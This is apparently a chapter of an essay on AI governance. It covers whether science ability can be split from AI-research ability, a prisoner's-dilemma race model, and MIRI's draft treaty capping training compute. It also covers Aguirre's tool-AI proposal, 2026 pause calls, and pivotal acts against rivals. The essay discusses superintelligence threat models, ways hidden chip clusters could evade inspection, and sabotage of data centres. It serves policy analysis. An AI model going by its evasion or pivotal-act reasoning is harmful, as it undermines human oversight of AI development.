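General-purpose models have improved at science and AI research together. Mythos 5 was better than Anthropic's earlier models both at predicting which altered viruses would assemble and at speeding up the training of a small language model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 reports that Mythos 5's September successor improved in both coding and novel scientific reasoning. This doesn't prove that one ability requires the other, because Anthropic trains its models for both.

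General models also have similar weaknesses in biology and AI research. Biologists who tested Mythos 5 found that it combined published ideas very well but rarely came up with new ones, and that it tended to accept a plan as given even after noticing flaws in it. When METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, gave it an open-ended research task, it made poor choices about which measures of success to focus on. The agents in the shadow evaluations had similar trouble. If poor judgement is what limits general models in both fields, a developer that improves it for biology will probably get a better AI researcher too.

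One small sign suggests that the ability to do frontier science can be separated from the ability to improve AI. Opus 4.8 sped up the training program 33-fold on average, compared with 51-fold for its predecessor, Opus 4.7. Its best attempts came close to Opus 4.7's best, but it usually stopped after one round of improvements, having concluded that the result was good enough. A developer might be able to make a model less persistent in AI research than in chemistry, but a user could tell the model to keep going.

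Some narrow tasks in frontier science don't need an AI that can do AI research. AlphaFold, for example, predicts protein structures but can't improve a training run. However, it doesn't choose which protein to study or write the software for a new experiment. An AI that did those things would need skills in programming and experimental design, and nobody has built one that has those skills for biology but lacks them for machine learning.

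A developer that wants the science now could therefore have people direct a collection of narrow systems, which would be slower, or use a general model and rely on permission and limited computing power. The second option would restrain the frontier only if the leading laboratory applied the limits to its own staff, but Anthropic and OpenAI are both increasingly using their models in their own research.

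## Agreements to forbid general systems and permit limited ones

A laboratory that kept its best model away from AI research, or gave up general models altogether, would lose ground to rivals that did neither. Paul Christiano made this point in his comment on Arbital about an AI that doesn't model minds. He wrote that it would be "shocking" if people accepted such a massive loss of effectiveness for safety. He thought they would do so only if every reasonable way of controlling a more capable AI had failed, and if either a very well-coordinated group had taken over the world or the world itself had become very well coordinated.

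Christiano was writing about one severe restriction. Other limits, such as leaving weapons research out of the training data, reduce an AI's usefulness much less, and developers may adopt them without coordinating. His objection applies to any limit that makes an AI noticeably less useful than its competitors.

### When limiting oneself is the losing choice

Suppose two developers, A and B, each choose between a limited system and a general one. (The numbers here are invented.) If they choose the same kind, they share the market and earn 6 points each. If only one builds a general system, it earns 10 and the other earns 2. Each general system also has a 3% chance of causing a catastrophe that costs both developers 100 points. One general system therefore takes 3 points off each developer's expected payoff, and two take off about 6. With A's payoff first, the results are:

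| | B builds a limited system | B builds a general system |
|---|---|---|
| **A builds a limited system** | 6, 6 | −1, 7 |
| **A builds a general system** | 7, −1 | 0, 0 |

A and B are in a prisoner's dilemma. Whatever B does, A gets one more point by building a general system. The same is true for B, so both build general systems and get 0, although they could have had 6 each.

A developer will switch to a general system if the reward exceeds the added expected loss. Switching always earns 4 more points and adds 3 points of expected loss. If the risk were 5%, the added loss would be 5 points, and both developers would stay limited without any agreement. They would also stay limited if their limited systems were so good that switching earned only 2 more points. Limited systems may be that good in protein prediction, where specialised systems have kept their lead, but they no longer are in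 mathematics. Developers may also disagree about the risk. If A puts it at 5% and B at 1%, A will stay limited and B will switch and take the lead.

It also matters whether a second general system adds to the danger. Suppose it adds none, because the developers use such similar methods that their systems are either both safe or both deadly. With a 5% risk, A would stay limited if B stayed limited (6 points against 5), but would build a general system if B built one (1 point against −3). Developers in this position need good evidence that the others have stopped, but not the threat of punishment. Elon Musk, who runs one of the competing companies, has indicated that he takes part in the race because it would happen even without him.

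In the original table, evidence isn't enough, because a developer gains by cheating even when the other complies. An enforceable agreement removes the incentive to cheat if the expected penalty is greater than the 1 point gained. If inspectors catch half of all violations, a penalty of just over 2 points is enough. If they catch one in a hundred, the penalty has to be more than 100 points, which is worse for the developer than the catastrophe.

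### MIRI's draft agreement

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, of MIRI's Technical Governance Team, drafted an enforceable agreement in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). They define superintelligence as an AI so superhuman that it could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. They would prefer to limit what an AI can do, but nobody can confidently predict this before training it. The draft therefore limits the computation used in training, which it counts in floating-point operations (FLOP), or single steps of arithmetic:

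- Above 10²⁴ FLOP, states would prohibit training.
- Between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, a developer would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site. It would have to show them its code and data, and could use only methods from an approved list.
- Below 10²² FLOP, a developer would need no permission.
- Models that already existed could receive no more than 10²³ FLOP of further training.

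These limits are strict. By mid-2025, between 50 and 100 models had already used more than 10²⁴ FLOP in training. Even the safety experiment in which O'Brien and colleagues tested data filtering would have needed approval, since each of its models took about 2.3 × 10²² FLOP to train, at roughly six operations per parameter for each token.

#### Forbidden and permitted research

A cap on computation would soon stop working if research continued as usual. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed for a given level of ability falls to a third each year. After four years, a model that once took 10²⁴ FLOP would take only about 1.2 × 10²², close to the level at which anyone may train without permission. The draft therefore restricts four kinds of research:

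- better methods for training general-purpose AI, if they would significantly raise its abilities or greatly cut its cost
- ways to spread training over many sites or otherwise get around the limits
- advances in making AI chips
- faster or more efficient chip designs

An international technical body would decide which parts of this work each state must monitor and which it must prohibit. States could not allow anyone to fund, teach or publish prohibited research.

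Research on particular applications would remain legal if it "does not advance general cognitive capabilities". The draft encourages work on drug discovery, materials, climate models and robots for specific tasks. The technical body could let developers exceed the training cap for uses it considered safe, such as self-driving cars and medical technology, so a specialised system could be larger than any new general one. People could also keep using the general models they already had.

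These exemptions go well beyond the one Yudkowsky suggested in *Time* magazine in March 2023, when he called for an indefinite, worldwide halt to large training runs. He wrote that he might make a single exception, for AI trained solely on problems in biology and biotechnology, without text from the internet, and not to the point where it started talking or planning. Such an AI would be close to a small version of Hubinger's STEM AI. Yudkowsky added that he would drop the exception immediately if it complicated the ban at all.

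MIRI's draft has no general rule against internet text and permits many more subjects. MIRI's governance researchers now seem comfortable with narrow AI, at least under international supervision. Yudkowsky did not co-write the draft, so it is weaker evidence of his current view.

#### How states would check

Within 120 days, states would have to place every large group of AI chips in a declared, monitored facility. A group counts as large if it has more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025. Sixteen H100s can reach 10²² FLOP in about a week but would need two years to reach 10²⁴, so Scher and colleagues think smaller groups are probably safe to leave alone.

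Inspectors would use cameras, measure power use, and rerun some of the declared work to see if the results matched. They could also require slow connections between chips, because chips must communicate much more to train a model than to run a finished one. Intelligence agencies would look for hidden sites, and states would offer asylum to whistleblowers.

The United States and China would initially govern the agreement together, each with a veto. An inspection of a suspected secret site would need the approval of both, so either could block an inspection on its own territory. Each would also gather its own intelligence, but the draft's inspection powers are weakest against these two countries, which are the most likely to build superintelligence.

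### Aguirre's three properties

MIRI's draft mainly limits the size of a training run. Anthony Aguirre, a physicist affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, would also regulate a system according to what it can do. Aguirre (2025), in *Keep the Future Human*, argues that the worst dangers come from systems that combine three properties:

- **Autonomy** is the ability to carry out complex actions or tasks with many steps without much human oversight. Self-driving cars have it, and GPT-4 does not.
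- **Generality** is the ability to do many kinds of task, including ones the system was not trained for. GPT-4 has it, and AlphaFold does not.
- **Intelligence** means matching human experts at the tasks the system does best. AlphaFold has it, and GPT-4 does not.

The more of these properties a system has, the more its developer would have to do:

| System | Before training | Before release |
|---|---|---|
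| Strong in none of the three | Nothing | Nothing |
| Strong in one | Nothing | Possibly a safety case, depending on the risk and use |
| Strong in two | Register with a national authority | Get approval for a safety case and independent audits |
| Strong in all three | Get approval for a safety plan | Guarantee a limit on the risk of major harm, and include an off-switch nobody can remove |
| Above the computing caps | Prohibited | Prohibited |

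A safety case is a documented argument that a system is safe enough. A developer could still build a system with all three properties by satisfying a regulator, although Aguirre speaks of closing the gates to AGI. The outright ban depends only on computation, and applies above 10²⁷ FLOP for training or 10²⁰ FLOP per second when the system runs. The training cap is 1,000 times as high as MIRI's, and no system had reached it when Aguirre wrote in March 2025.

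Because regulation takes years, Aguirre would change liability law first. The developer of a system strong in all three properties would have to pay for any harm the system did, even without proof of fault. Executives could face criminal charges for gross negligence. A developer could return to ordinary liability by showing that its system was weak, narrow or passive. In the payoff table, this would raise the cost of building a general system and so favour limited ones. But no company could pay for the end of civilisation, so lawsuits would deter moderate disasters better than the worst ones.

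Aguirre calls the permitted systems "Tool AI". A tool may have two of the properties, and several tools may work together under human control, much as in Drexler's proposal. Some tools need little computation. By Aguirre's figures, training AlphaFold took about 2 × 10²⁰ FLOP, a hundred-thousandth of what GPT-4 took, so under MIRI's draft anyone could train it without asking permission.

### Drawing and policing the line

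Both proposals depend on telling limited systems from general ones. Aguirre acknowledges that greatly increasing one of the three properties tends to increase the others, and that it may be hard to build a very capable general system that people can't easily make autonomous. Under Aguirre's definition, a system that people can easily make autonomous already counts as autonomous. For example, a company could sell a powerful language model that only answers questions, and a customer could turn it into an agent with a fairly simple program. The leading models of late 2026 already work as agents, so by these definitions they are strong in all three properties.

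A narrow system can also be dangerous in its one subject. Aguirre would regulate an expert virology AI more strictly than the table requires, even if it were narrow and passive. Hubinger's STEM AI is harder to classify because it covers all of science and so might count as general.

MIRI's draft has a similar problem with research, because methods developed for weather simulations may also help train language models. Scher and colleagues offer no definition that settles such cases. They would let the technical body answer researchers' questions and redraw the boundary as the field changed, much as American officials decide what counts as a nuclear secret. This is a reasonable way to handle unforeseen cases, but a cautious body might forbid a lot of useful mathematics.

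#### Secret projects and existing models

According to Anthropic, training runs are far easier to hide than missile silos. Scher and colleagues agree that this is true of small runs. They think intelligence agencies could easily find a site with 100,000 advanced chips and could probably find one with 10,000. They are unsure about 1,000, and expect great difficulty below 100. They propose combining the search for chips with limits on research, so that any group small enough to escape detection would also be too small to build anything dangerous. The plan could fail if somebody found a way to build dangerous systems with few chips.

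The draft also lets people keep running existing models, because in August 2025 these did not seem able to contribute much to building superintelligence. That assumption is weaker now that AI does much of the research on AI. Scher and colleagues warned that once an AI could substantially automate this research, governments would have to control what people did with it as well as what they trained. Inspectors would have to determine whether a data centre full of agents was working on batteries or on better training methods, which is much harder than telling whether its chips are training a model. A treaty signed today would probably need more intrusive checks than the 2025 draft describes, or would have to ban some existing models.

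#### Countries that stay out

Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If the United States and China both stopped but nobody enforced the halt elsewhere, another country might catch up in a couple of years. They expect most states to follow if the two countries lead. Members of the agreement could keep buying and using AI chips, while countries outside it would lose access to them.

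A country that wanted to withdraw would have to give a year's notice and surrender or disable its large groups of chips. If a country still tried to build superintelligence, members could impose sanctions and, as a last resort, sabotage or bomb its data centres. These threats might work against a small country that imports all its chips. They are much less credible against a state with nuclear weapons and its own chip factories, so the agreement depends on China and the United States both wanting it.

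#### What people would give up

MIRI's team admits that its agreement would give up useful abilities, impose costs on industry and end the American lead in AI. Aguirre thinks people might lose "surprisingly little", because scientists could do a great deal with existing models and specialised tools. Aguirre cites an economist's view that the models of the time could support 20 or 30 years of strong economic growth even if nobody trained larger ones. Results in biology support Aguirre's view more than results in mathematics do.

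Aguirre also argues that waiting does less harm than rushing, because people can still build AGI later, once they know how to do it safely, and almost everyone will still benefit. This argument is strong for a delay of a few years. The halt MIRI proposes might last decades, and many people would die in that time of diseases that a more general AI might have cured. Whether such a long halt is justified depends mostly on how likely one thinks a catastrophe is. Scher and colleagues consider even a 10% chance of human extinction unacceptable.

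They also respond to the objection that monitoring chips and researchers would help authoritarian governments. They accept that states could abuse this monitoring, but think that without an agreement, between one and ten people might control a superintelligence. This comparison is fair only if superintelligence is likely to arrive soon and obey its makers. If it is far off, the monitoring would be the larger danger to freedom.

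### Calls for a slowdown in 2026

In June 2026, Anthropic wrote that the world should have the option to slow or temporarily pause the development of the most advanced AI. It expected to join a pause if the other leading developers did too and everyone could verify that they had. The developers would also have to agree on what would trigger the pause, what would end it and who would settle disputes. Anthropic warned of an "enormous" incentive to cheat, because anyone who secretly continued could take the lead.

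Critics doubted that Anthropic's proposal was sincere. Outlook Business' *Anthropic says AI can build itself, asks rivals to slow down* reports that David Sacks, a former AI adviser to President Trump, accused the company of warning about disaster and then racing ahead. The AI researcher Gary Marcus said Anthropic wanted people to discuss an option it did not plan to take, and linked this to its expected stock-market listing. Five days after making its proposal, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The releases don't show that the offer was insincere, since a developer that will stop only if others do has reason to continue until they stop.

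Goldstein (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*, supports the attempt but considers China perhaps the greatest obstacle, and notes that Anthropic's text never mentions China. Goldstein thinks China is interested in safeguards largely as a way to reduce the American lead. The American government, meanwhile, was treating advanced AI as something to keep from other countries. That same month, citing national security, it ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals' access to its two newest models.

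Britain has made the most prominent recent proposal by a government. In September, Prime Minister Andy Burnham said the country would use its 2027 presidency of the G20, a group of major economies, to broker a global agreement on AI, as Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency*. On 30 November he called for a "Manchester Compact", which the Prime Minister's Office describes in *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026). It has four aims:

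- AI does what people want, and people can tell when it is going wrong and step in.
- Developers are open about the risks and report incidents quickly.
- Independent experts can check how developers manage those risks.
- AI serves science and medicine and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

The announcement is much weaker than MIRI's draft or Aguirre's plan. It contains no cap on training and no ban on general systems, so a company could comply while building the most general AI it could, provided people remained in control. It is unclear how anyone would ensure that. The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) reports that Britain's AI Security Institute sees "significant limitations" in current safety methods, and no reliable proof that they will work on more powerful systems. Burnham's government also wants an international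 agreement before it introduces a dedicated AI law at home, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026).

### Stopping rivals by treaty or by pivotal act

Christiano's two forms of coordination roughly match the two ways of stopping rivals, which are a pivotal act that one group imposes on everyone else and a treaty that governments hold one another to.

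A treaty requires no new AI, whereas a pivotal act requires somebody to build a powerful one and get its goals right enough the first time. But governments have to agree to the treaty before anybody builds a dangerous AI. MIRI's 2017 plan needed a project with a large technical lead, while its draft treaty would have the leader give up its advantage. A failed pivotal act could kill everyone at once, but a treaty may fail gradually, as algorithms improve and states hide chips, which gives its members some chance to notice and respond.

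MIRI's draft agreement and a company's secret plan to disable its rivals could both end with an attack on a data centre. Under the agreement, though, states would publish their reasons and face a review afterwards, and they would try other measures first except in an emergency. That answers part of Critch's objection to the company's plan, but a country that never signed would be unlikely to consider the attack more legitimate.

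Under a treaty, a minimal AI would also no longer have to stop other developers, so it could work on medicine or materials, or be the first cautious step after the halt. Scher and colleagues suggest that governments might lift the restrictions once alignment researchers had years of proven success and the world had a single, globally monitored project. That project would have no rival six months behind it, so it could build an AI much less useful than a general one without being overtaken.
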